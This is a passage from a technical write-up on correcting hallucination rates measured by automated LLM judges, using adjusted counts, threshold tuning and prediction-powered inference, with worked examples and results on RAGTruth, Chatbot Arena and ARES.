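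The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the adjustment. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, derived the same formula for text classifiers, which could be used to count the news articles about a topic each month. *Semi-automated estimation of weighted rates for e-commerce catalog quality monitoring* notes that others had found it before Forman. Lee and colleagues applied it to language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies their estimator as Rogan and Gladen's.

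The adjusted count requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the new claims as on the calibration set, but the two sets can have different error rates. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer it to prediction-powered inference, a related method that can have lower variance.

### Estimates outside the possible range

The formula fails when J is zero, because the judge then flags supported and unsupported claims equally often, so its flags give no information about which claims are supported. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge does better than guessing.

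Even with a good judge, the formula can give an impossible rate. If the judge above happened to flag only 8% of a system's claims, the formula would give −3.3%. Forman limits the estimate to between 0% and 100%, so here it becomes zero.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. Correcting for these error rates would change a raw share of 10% similar pairs to 8.1%. Any raw share below the false-alarm rate of 3.2% becomes zero, so the method can't distinguish a small share from none.

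Error rates are also hard to correct when the judge misses most errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge caught only about a fifth of the defects in transaction agents' work. In one setting it flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct. In other settings, a flag rate of 10% would correspond to a true defect rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the accuracy assumed for the judge. The paper treats this as an order-of-magnitude estimate only.

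### A confidence interval for the corrected rate

The corrected rate is uncertain partly because the judge has checked a limited number of new claims, and partly because its sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues account for both. Their formula is for accuracy, which is 1 − e. In terms of the error rate, the variance is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + e²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + (1 − e)²·q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J².

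Here n is the number of new claims, and the calibration set contains m0 unsupported and m1 supported claims.

- The first term is the sampling error in the flag rate. It shrinks as the judge checks more claims.
- The second is the uncertainty about specificity. It has the weight e², so it matters little for a system with few errors and a lot for a system with many.
- The third is the uncertainty about sensitivity, with the weight (1 − e)². For a good system, this is usually the largest term.

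Dividing by J² magnifies all three. If the numerator is the same, the variance is four times as large at a J of 0.3 as at a J of 0.6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* traces this scaling to earlier work in epidemiology.

Suppose the judge flags 130 of 1,000 new claims, and the calibration set has 100 claims of each kind. The corrected rate of 5% then has a standard error of 5.1 points, and about 87% of the variance comes from uncertainty about sensitivity. Running the judge on a million claims would reduce the standard error only to 4.8 points, because the developer would still have the same human labels.

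Lee and colleagues' 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, with some adjustments for small samples. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of the calibration set, and about two accepted and two flagged claims to the new data. If a judge catches ten out of ten unsupported claims, they therefore estimate its specificity as 11 out of 12, or 92%, rather than exactly 100% with no uncertainty. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly and cut it off at 0% and 100%.

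In the example, the interval runs from 0% to about 14%. It includes the raw flag rate of 13%, so 200 human labels aren't enough to show that the raw rate is too high for this system.

The formula treats claims as independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same response. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* avoided this problem by drawing whole papers at random 10,000 times. Each time, it also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then applied the correction. A developer could do the same with whole responses.

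### Dividing the human labels between the classes

For a fixed number of human labels, the width of the interval depends on how many are for supported claims and how many for unsupported ones. Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

m0/m1 = F/(1 − F) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)).

The first factor is the ratio of flagged to accepted claims in the new data. The second compares the judge's error rates on the two classes. More labels should therefore go to the class that is more common and on which the judge is less accurate.

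With a flag rate of 13%, the first factor is 0.15 and the second is √3, or 1.73. Of 200 labels, 41 should go to unsupported claims and 159 to supported ones. This split lowers the standard error from 5.1 to 4.2 points. If the flag rate were 40%, the rule would assign 107 labels to unsupported claims and 93 to supported ones.

The developer doesn't know q0 and q1 in advance, so the procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, ten labelled claims of each kind. The pilot gives rough estimates of both values, and the rule then determines how to allocate the remaining labels.

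The rule assumes that both rates are close to 1. For the judge in the example, minimising the variance formula directly gives 15 unsupported and 185 supported claims, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The gain is tiny, and a calibration set with only 15 unsupported claims would be poor for correcting the rate of a worse system.

The rule is hard to follow in practice because nobody knows a claim's class before labelling it. If 5% of claims are unsupported, someone has to read about 820 claims to find 41 unsupported ones. Searching only the claims that the judge flagged would be quicker, but the judge would have rejected every unsupported claim in that sample, so its estimated specificity would be 100% whatever its true value. The rule is easier to follow with an existing collection of labelled claims.

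### How well the interval works

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in a simulation with the same judge (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7). Each run used 1,000 new items and 200 calibration items, half from each class, and they did 10,000 runs at each of 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%. The corrected interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every accuracy. At most accuracies, an interval around the raw rate almost never contained it. The allocation rule produced shorter intervals than an equal split.

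They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, the source of the human preferences in their ranking test. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they estimated how often people preferred each of the six models. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the human-labelled pairs for calibration. The 95% intervals contained the human figure in 95% to 99% of splits, depending on the model, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. These tests support the mathematics more than its use on faithfulness, because the simulation held the judge's accuracy constant and the real data were preferences between answers.

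Someone with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and estimate the error rate directly from them. If 200 randomly chosen claims from the system have an error rate of 5%, the standard error of that rate is 1.5 points, much less than the 4 or 5 points for the corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using, assuming a very large calibration set and unlimited new claims. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the corrected rate has lower variance than direct counting only when the true error rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task. For a faithful system, the correction therefore saves labour mainly when one calibration set is reused for many systems. This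 reuse assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

### Moving the threshold

If a judge returns a score, as MiniCheck does, a simpler remedy is to move the threshold for accepting a claim until the flag rate on the calibration set equals the human-labelled error rate. If people found 100 of 1,000 claims unsupported, the developer sets the threshold just above the hundredth-lowest score.

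This removes the bias on the calibration set because the number of supported claims the judge wrongly flags now equals the number of unsupported claims it wrongly accepts. The method uses only the total of the labels, not the labels of individual claims. It also doesn't divide by J, so it avoids the magnified errors of the adjusted count.

But the two kinds of mistake balance at only one error rate. Suppose a developer tunes the threshold on a system with 10% unsupported claims and gets a specificity of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.967. In every 100 claims, the judge misses three of the ten unsupported ones and wrongly flags three of the 90 supported ones, so the flag rate is 10%. In another system, where 30% of claims are unsupported, the judge catches 21 of the 30 unsupported claims and wrongly flags about two of the 70 supported ones, so the flag rate is only 23%.

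In general, if the calibration system has an error rate of c, a threshold tuned for zero bias gives

F = c + J(e − c).

The remaining bias is (1 − J)(c − e). Since J is 0.667, the measured difference between the two systems is a third smaller than the true difference. The judge overstates the error rate of a system better than the calibration system and understates that of a worse one. An adjusted count with the same sensitivity and specificity would correct the 23% to 30%.

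Forman calls balancing the two kinds of mistake in this way "ill-conceived", because the balance depends on how common each class is. The paper's experiments varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, a range so wide that a threshold that suits one dataset will be badly wrong for another. That share may vary much less among the systems a developer compares.

### The comparison on RAGTruth

Godbole and Jia compared both methods on the four parts of RAGTruth, using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as the judge. They calibrated on the labelled claims of one system and estimated the error rates of the other five, repeating this for each of the six systems. They also tried a third method, which chooses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on the calibration system.

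The table shows how far the estimates were from the human-labelled error rates, in percentage points. Each cell gives the mean absolute error over the five held-out systems, with the error for the worst system in brackets. Both figures are averages over the six choices of calibration system.

| Method | CNN/DM | Recent News | MARCO | Yelp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 3.9 (6.1) | 3.0 (5.9) | 14.4 (22.3) | 15.4 (29.7) |
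| Adjusted count | 15.3 (21.5) | 10.5 (18.8) | 7.2 (12.1) | 26.9 (43.7) |
| Threshold for zero bias | 1.9 (4.0) | 2.3 (5.0) | 3.4 (6.7) | 6.0 (13.1) |
| Threshold for balanced accuracy | 14.8 (19.6) | 10.2 (18.8) | 20.2 (27.9) | 19.3 (31.2) |

Tuning for zero bias reduced the average error on all four datasets. The adjusted count helped only on MARCO, and tuning for balanced accuracy didn't help on any of them.

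Tuning for zero bias reduced the error in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and calibration system. The exception was Recent News with Mistral-7B, where the error rose from 3.3 to 4.3 points. The adjusted count reduced the error in 12 of the 24, so its poor averages come partly from a few very large errors. The next table shows where these occurred. Each cell gives the calibration system's own error rate in per cent, followed by the mean absolute error of the adjusted count on the other five systems, in points.

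| Calibration system | CNN/DM | Recent News | MARCO | Yelp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8 / 65.6 | 0.8 / 11.2 | 1.9 / 22.9 | 2.7 / 52.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.9 / 18.2 | 1.9 / 32.3 | 0.6 / 5.6 | 3.5 / 62.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.8 / 2.1 | 5.4 / 8.4 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 19.5 / 11.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.6 / 1.8 | 10.3 / 3.6 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 26.7 / 8.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5 / 2.4 | 11.1 / 3.2 | 7.0 / 3.6 | 24.5 / 8.3 |
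| Mistral-7B | 13.5 / 1.8 | 16.2 / 4.3 | 8.4 / 3.9 | 21.7 / 17.7 |

The largest errors all come from calibrating on the two GPT models, which made the fewest mistakes. On CNN/DM, calibrating on GPT-3.5 raised the average error from 4.5 points without correction to 65.6. In the worst single case, the method estimated an error rate of 100% for a system whose true rate was 13.5%, an error of 86.5 points. Calibrating on any of the four weaker systems gave an average error of about 2 points on CNN/DM, nearly the same as zero-bias tuning.

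This explanation fits Recent News less well, because the adjusted count made the estimates worse there even when the calibration system had many errors. The uncorrected rates were already accurate to within about 3 points, so the correction could improve them only slightly, and it added noise.

Zero-bias tuning did well despite Forman's objection because the error rates within each dataset were fairly close. On CNN/DM they range from 0.8% to 13.5%, so even if a third of the gap between two systems disappeared, the resulting error would be at most about 4 points. The method's average error was largest on Yelp, where the rates range from 2.7% to 26.7%.

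### Too few unsupported claims

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 shows why a good calibration system causes such failures. If the calibration set contains hundreds of supported claims but only ten unsupported ones, the judge catches seven of the ten on average, but five or fewer about 15% of the time. If it catches exactly five, the developer estimates its specificity as 0.5 instead of 0.7 and J as 0.4 instead of 0.6.

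The developer then applies the correction to a system with a true error rate of 30%. The judge flags 28% of its claims. The corrected estimate is (0.28 − 0.10)/0.4, or 45%, which is 15 points too high, whereas the raw rate was 2 points too low.

The estimate shifts less if the judge, by chance, catches more of the ten claims than if it catches fewer. It is 22.5% if the judge catches nine and 90% if it catches only three. A small J inflates the estimate so much that a few missed claims can make a moderately unfaithful system look almost entirely unfaithful.

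The same mistake matters much less for a faithful system. With a true rate of 5% and a flag rate of 13%, the estimate based on five catches would be 7.5% instead of 5%. The difference is small because of the weight e² in the variance formula. A calibration set from a faithful system can therefore be adequate for other faithful systems but useless for less faithful ones.

The CNN/DM failure fits this account. The published flag rates and errors match what the formula would give if the judge had caught only about a sixth of GPT-3.5's few unsupported claims. Over the whole dataset, it caught 63% of unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia advise against using the system with the lowest error rate for calibration.

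Forman found a similar weakness on 21 text-classification tasks. With only ten positive training examples, the adjusted count was too low, but it approached the true share as positive examples were added. These examples also trained the classifier, so the comparison with a ready-made judge isn't exact.

Another method in the same paper did much better with ten examples. It records the distribution of scores for known positives and for known negatives, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the scores of the new items. The method needs a judge whose scores vary, but most trained faithfulness checkers give scores close to 0 or 1.

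A further safeguard, described in the patent *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class* (2009), is to compute an adjusted count at several thresholds, discard those where the rates of true and false flags are too close together, and take the median or average of the rest. This protects against a single bad threshold, but every estimate still depends on the same ten labelled claims, so the direct remedy is to label more unsupported claims.

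### Choosing between the two thresholds

Collot and colleagues advise developers to choose the threshold that maximises J. Maximising J also maximises balanced accuracy, so this is the same tuning that made the estimates worse on all four parts of RAGTruth. The advice and the result are compatible because they concern different uses of the judge.

Collot and colleagues want to compare systems, so only the slope of the line relating flag rate to error rate matters to them. The intercept also matters to Godbole and Jia, who want the error rate of each system. Maximising J makes the line steeper but does nothing to bring the flag rate close to the error rate.

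The invented example below shows one judge at two thresholds. The first gives zero bias at an error rate of 10%, as before. The second flags more claims. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, which raises J from 0.667 to 0.8.

| True error rate (%) | Flag rate, zero-bias threshold (%) | Flag rate, higher-J threshold (%) | Higher-J threshold with adjusted count (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 2 |
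| 10 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 10 |
| 30 | 23.3 | 34.0 | 30 |
| 50 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 50 |

The measured difference between the systems at 10% and 30% is 13 points with the zero-bias threshold and 16 with the higher-J threshold. But the higher-J threshold gives a raw rate of 18% for the system with 10% unsupported claims. Maximising J makes sense if the developer only needs differences between systems, or will correct the rates afterwards with enough labels of both kinds. Zero-bias tuning is better for reporting a raw rate on systems similar to the calibration system. The last column assumes that the developer knows q0 and q1 exactly.

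Scarce labels also make it hard to find the threshold that maximises J. If a calibration set has 10 unsupported and 990 supported claims, catching one more unsupported claim raises the specificity by 10 points. Balanced accuracy then improves even if the judge wrongly flags up to 98 more supported claims, which would raise the flag rate by almost 10 points. A single difficult claim can therefore change the threshold substantially. On CNN/DM, tuning for balanced accuracy on GPT-3.5's claims produced an average error of 37 points on the other systems, while tuning for zero bias on the same claims produced an average error of 2.3 points.

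Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on different labelled data from those used to assess the judge, because a threshold fitted to a few claims will look better on those claims than on new ones. The same applies to an adjusted count computed at a tuned threshold, since an inflated J makes the correction too small. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, uses a judge that flags too many violations. It reports the uncorrected estimate as its main result, with the corrected one beside it to show how much the judge's errors could matter.

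## Combining a few human labels with many automatic verdicts

An adjusted count uses human labels only to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the labelled claims come from the system under evaluation, they also give a direct estimate of its error rate, which the adjusted count ignores. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's flag rate on many unlabelled claims and subtracts its average error on a small labelled sample:

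ê = F − (F_L − e_L).

Here F is the flag rate on the unlabelled claims, F_L is the flag rate on the labelled sample, and e_L is the share of that sample that people found unsupported. Suppose the judge flags 14% of 1,000 unlabelled claims. In a random sample of 200 other claims from the same system, it flags 26 (13%), while people find 10 unsupported (5%). The judge's bias on the sample is 13 − 5 = 8 points, so the estimated share of unsupported claims is 14 − 8 = 6%.

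Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the 95% interval for n unlabelled and m labelled items as

ê ± 1.96 √(s²/m + F(1 − F)/n),

where s² is the variance of the difference between verdict and label, each coded as 0 or 1. The first term usually dominates because n is large, so the width depends mainly on how often the judge and the annotators disagree. The method needs no assumption about what kinds of mistakes the judge makes. It does assume that both sets of items come from the same population, although the paper also covers some forms of shift between them.

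PPI can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed when the predictions are good. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labelled images with PPI and 449 without it. Across six scientific applications, the reduction ranged from 15% to 60%.

### How much weight to give the judge

With a poor judge, PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ:

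ê = e_L + λ(F − F_L).

This estimate starts from the human labels and moves up or down if the judge flags a larger or smaller share of the unlabelled claims than of the labelled ones. A λ of 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone, and a λ of 1 gives the PPI estimate. The adjusted count also fits this formula, with λ = 1/J, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from the same labelled sample.

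Suppose the judge in the example caught 7 of the 10 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 19 of the 190 supported ones. Its sensitivity is then 0.9 and its specificity 0.7, the same as in earlier examples.

| Method | λ | Estimated error rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.21 | 5.2 |
| PPI | 1 | 6.0 |
| Adjusted count | 1.67 | 6.7 |

PPI++ uses the λ that gives the lowest variance:

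λ = n/(n + m) × J·e(1 − e)/(F(1 − F)).

It is only 0.21 here because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. Both samples come from the same system, so the one-point gap between their flag rates is due to chance. The gap is weak evidence that the labelled sample contains fewer errors than usual, and PPI++ makes a small adjustment for it.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) relates the best λ to the correlation between the human label and the prediction. If the judge is no better than guessing, the correlation and λ are both zero. PPI++ then uses only the human labels, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, whereas the adjusted count divides by zero.

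*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives an estimator with the lowest possible variance in large samples. The estimator replaces each verdict with the probability that a claim with that verdict is unsupported. In the labelled sample above, 7 of the 26 flagged claims (27%) and 3 of the 174 accepted claims (1.7%) were unsupported. Averaging these probabilities over all 1,200 claims gives 5.2%, the same as PPI++.

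PPI++ and the efficient estimator are equivalent in large samples when verdicts are yes or no, but they can differ when the judge gives scores. PPI++ can only multiply every score by the same constant, while the efficient estimator can fit a curve. In one simulation, a judge sorted items into categories 1, 2 and 3. The true average quality was 1 in the first category, 2 in the second and anywhere from 3 to 9 in the third. All the corrected intervals contained the true mean about as often as they should, but the efficient estimator's were the narrowest when the relationship between category and quality was far from a straight line.

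### How precise the methods are

*Efficient Inference* also proves that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than the adjusted count for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. The proof assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the population being measured. The table shows standard errors in percentage points, calculated from the paper's variance formulas for the judge above with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled claims.

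| True error rate (%) | Human labels alone | PPI | PPI++ | Adjusted count |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

At a 5% error rate, PPI is much less precise than counting the unsupported claims in the labelled sample. The sample contains about 10 unsupported claims but about 22 mistakes by the judge, and PPI has to estimate the net effect of those mistakes. PPI++ avoids this loss of precision by giving the judge little weight, but it is only slightly more precise than using the human labels alone.

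The paper's simulations used 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 80%. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than PPI's. When both were 60%, the adjusted count's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator. The adjusted count was also noticeably biased when only about 20 items had labels.

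Maximum likelihood estimates the error rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity together from all the data. It has the same large-sample variance as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses a constrained version of maximum likelihood that can also allow the judge's accuracy to differ between kinds of output.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* used real data to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 human votes, a random tenth of which served as the labelled sample. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood. They were 35 to 44 points wide for PPI and 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100, for the adjusted count.

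The comparison does not include an estimate from human labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes would give an interval roughly 25 points wide without any judge, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing. This is unsurprising, since their Youden's J was between 0.14 and 0.46. By the variance formulas, such judges improve precision by at most as much as 2% to 28% more human labels would.

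### When the labels come from another system

PPI is more precise when the labelled claims come from the system under evaluation, but it can be badly wrong when they come from a different system. Suppose a developer labels claims from a system with a 5% error rate and applies the correction to a system with a 30% error rate. The judge still has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7.

On the labelled system, the judge flags 13% of claims when the true error rate is 5%, so its bias is +8 points. On the new system, where the true rate is 30%, it flags 0.7 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 28%, so its bias is −2 points. PPI gives 20% for the new system because it subtracts the 8 points measured on the labelled one, but the judge's bias changes with the error rate. The adjusted count gives (0.28 − 0.10)/0.6 = 30%, which is correct.

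In general, if the labelled claims have an error rate of c, PPI's expected estimate for a system with error rate e is

c + J(e − c).

This is the same formula as for a threshold tuned to zero bias, so PPI also shrinks the difference between systems. PPI++ shrinks it even more because it gives more weight to the human labels. With λ = 0.21, it estimates an error rate of about 8% for the system whose actual rate is 30%. Only λ = 1/J removes the bias, and PPI++ is then the same as the adjusted count.

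Lee and colleagues tested this kind of shift by modifying their earlier simulation, with the same judge and sample sizes. True accuracy was 50% in the new data and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Only the adjusted count remained unbiased throughout. The table converts these accuracies to error rates and gives the large-sample estimate that each formula implies, in per cent, when the true error rate in the new data is 50%. Conditional calibration, like the efficient estimator, uses the probability that a flagged or an accepted item is wrong.

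| Method | Calibration error rate 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw flag rate | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Calibration labels alone | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| PPI | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Conditional calibration | 34 | 50 | 68 |
| Adjusted count | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the first column, PPI is no better than the raw flag rate. This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out at an error rate of 25%, so the calibration set shows no bias to correct.

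Such shifts are likely in practice. Lee and colleagues point out that human labels are expensive, so developers collect them in advance and reuse them, while new outputs arrive in batches with different error rates. The error rate in a general benchmark may also be quite different from that of a developer's own system. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), for example, tests judges on a balanced sample of 1,100 items from LLM-AggreFact. Those items could supply q0 and q1 for an adjusted count, but not PPI's correction for the developer's system.

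The simulation favours the adjusted count because it keeps the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice, both can vary between the systems being judged. For example, GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected far more of Llama-2-70B's supported claims than of GPT-4's. PPI remains valid when they vary because it measures the judge's average error separately for each system, but this requires a new set of human labels each time.

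### When the judge is worth using

A developer who labels claims from every new system could simply count the unsupported ones among them. With the same number of labels, the adjusted count is more precise only if the judge meets Lee and colleagues' condition of about 85% sensitivity and specificity.

The variance formulas show where this figure comes from. If both rates equal q and the judge can check unlimited new claims, an adjusted count based on m labels is as precise as a direct count of

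m × J²e(1 − e)/(q(1 − q))

labels. Since e(1 − e) is at most ¼, this can exceed m only if J² is greater than 4q(1 − q). That requires a J above 0.71, or a q above 85.4%.

Judges fall short of this on LLM-AggreFact. The best judge of 2024 had a balanced accuracy of about 77%, and the engine and frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tested in 2026 both had about 80%. The table shows how many human labels a direct count would need to match the precision of an adjusted count that uses 200.

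| Sensitivity and specificity (%) | True error rate 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 77 | 16 | 69 | 82 |
| 80 | 21 | 95 | 113 |
| 90 | 68 | 299 | 356 |

If 5% of a system's claims are unsupported, a developer who uses 200 human labels to calibrate a typical current judge would estimate that rate only as precisely as by counting about 21 labels directly. Even with a judge that has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 68 directly counted labels.

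PPI++ doesn't have this problem because it keeps the direct count. In large samples, it is equivalent to the best weighted average of two independent estimates, the direct count and the adjusted count, so it is as precise as a direct count of 200 labels plus the number in the table. With an 80% judge and a 5% error rate, the total is 221 labels. A useless judge neither improves the estimate nor makes it worse.

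This guarantee holds only in large samples, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same labels. If only 10 of 200 claims are unsupported, the estimated λ can be quite inaccurate, and the error it adds may cancel out a gain as small as 21 labels.

Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a judge will help. For the judge in the example (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7), the gain at a 5% error rate is equivalent to 36 extra labels. Swapping its sensitivity and specificity leaves its balanced accuracy at 80% but reduces the gain to 17 labels, because the judge then wrongly flags 30% of supported claims.

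### PPI for answers based on retrieved passages

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies PPI to systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. Its three judges check whether the passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. Each judge is a model with about 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on synthetic questions and answers. PPI then uses a few hundred human labels to correct the judges' scores.

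They tested faithfulness on two sets of human-labelled answers, using 200 labels for each.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CNN/DM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers evaluated | 707 | 510 |
| Judge's accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| True share unfaithful (%) | 54.2 | 14.1 |
| ARES estimate (%) | 52.2 | 16.5 |

Both estimates are within 2.5 points of the truth, but counting the 200 labels directly would often have come just as close, so this doesn't show that the judge helped. The standard error of that count would be about 3.5 points on the first set and 2.5 on the second. On CNN/DM, accepting every answer would have been 85.9% accurate, slightly better than the judge. The judge disagreed with the human label on 16% of those answers, which makes plain PPI less precise than the 200 labels alone, however many answers the judge checks. PPI++, published the same month as ARES, would have given this judge's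 verdicts less weight.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report interval widths only for the other two qualities. On real question-answering systems, the 95% intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for passage relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance. They contained the true value more than 95% of the time.

They also used ARES to rank nine mock systems, made by mixing good and bad examples so that their success rates rose from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. ARES used the same 300 labels for all nine. Labelling 150 examples from each system instead took 1,350 labels and ranked the systems less accurately, with a Kendall's tau 0.08 lower on average. These tests also covered only the two kinds of relevance, because the datasets had no human-labelled hallucinations.

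The success of these rankings is stronger evidence for the judges than for PPI, because a single labelled set gives every system the same correction, which can't change their order. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report better rankings with PPI, but at most one more of the 36 pairs of systems is in the right order, and the shared correction can't be the cause. That correction also can't be right for all nine success rates unless the judge is perfect.

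In a separate test, the ARES paper varied the number of labels from 25 to 400 and concluded that ARES needs at least 150. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Kendall's tau for passage relevance was 0.44 with 100 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 1.0 with 400. Part of this improvement may come from better judges, because ARES also uses the labels to decide when to stop training them. This reuse breaks PPI's requirement that the judge be independent of the labelled sample. A judge chosen for doing well on those labels may do worse on new answers, so the correction may be too small.

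Replacing the human labels with 500 GPT-4 labels lowered Kendall's tau by 0.05 to 0.30 in most settings. It also changes what PPI estimates, because PPI then corrects the judge's rate towards GPT-4's verdicts, including any bias in them.

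## When a correction makes the estimate worse

A developer who can't label claims from every new system will want to measure the judge once and reuse the result. The adjusted count allows this only if we assume that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new claims as on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that developers usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both. But the same judge can make more mistakes on longer sources or on claims worded differently, and the correction then magnifies the difference.

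Let q1′ and q0′ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set, and q1 and q0 its rates on the new claims. With plenty of data, the corrected estimate differs from the true error rate e by

[(q1′ − q1)(1 − e) + (q0 − q0′)e]/J′,

where J′ = q0′ + q1′ − 1. A fall in sensitivity makes the estimate too high, and a fall in specificity makes it too low. For a system with few errors, sensitivity matters far more.

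### From short sources to long ones

Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on short articles, where its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.70. The judge then checks claims about long reports. There it overlooks some of the evidence, perhaps because of where it stands in the report, and its sensitivity falls to 0.85. If 10% of the new claims are unsupported, the judge flags

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 20.5%.

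Correcting this with the rates from the short articles gives

(0.205 − 0.05)/0.65 = 24%.

The raw rate was 10.5 points too high, and the corrected rate is almost 14 points too high. In this example, a fall in sensitivity of just over three points is enough to make the corrected rate less accurate than the raw one. With the rates for long reports, the same formula gives (0.205 − 0.15)/0.55 = 10%, which is correct.

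The correction also makes false differences larger. If the system's error rate is 10% on the short articles too, the judge flags 11.5% of their claims. The system is then equally faithful on articles and reports, but the raw rates differ by 9 points and the corrected rates differ by 14.

Changing how the judge receives the source can have a similar effect. In the 500-token test by Godbole and Jia, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had lower sensitivity and higher specificity on pieces than on whole sources. With its average sensitivity and specificity on pieces, it would flag 25.5% of claims when 10% are unsupported. Correcting this figure with the whole-source rates would lower it only to 23.7%.

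### Copying and paraphrasing

A judge's accuracy can also depend on how closely a claim follows the source's wording. All five judges that Godbole and Jia tested rejected supported claims more often when the claims paraphrased the source, and accepted unsupported claims more often when the claims copied its wording.

The judge is therefore likely to pass a summary that copies a sentence but changes one figure, and it may fail an accurate paraphrase. Overlap in wording may not be the direct cause, since claims that share few words with the source may also require more inference, which would make them harder to check. The cause hardly matters for a correction, because the judge's error rates differ between systems either way.

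In the earlier example, 5% of each system's claims were unsupported, but the judge flagged about 8% of the claims from the system that copied and 18% from the one that paraphrased. Calibrating on the copying system gives estimates of 5% for that system and 20% for the paraphrasing one. Calibrating on the paraphrasing system gives 5% for that system and −12% for the copying one, which becomes zero under the usual limits of 0% and 100%.

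A developer could also lower the flag rate without removing any errors by training a system to quote more. Godbole and Jia cite work by Sanjana Ramprasad and Byron Wallace in which edits that kept a text's meaning could improve its factuality score. Godbole and Jia advise researchers who say that one system hallucinates less than another to validate the judge on claims from both, and benchmark designers to include claims from every level of overlap in their validation.

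### One calibration set for two systems

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, considers two systems that share a calibration set. The adjusted difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. If part of the raw difference is false because the judge treats the two systems differently, the correction multiplies that part by 1/J, which is 1.5 at a J of 0.65, 3.3 at 0.3 and 10 at 0.1.

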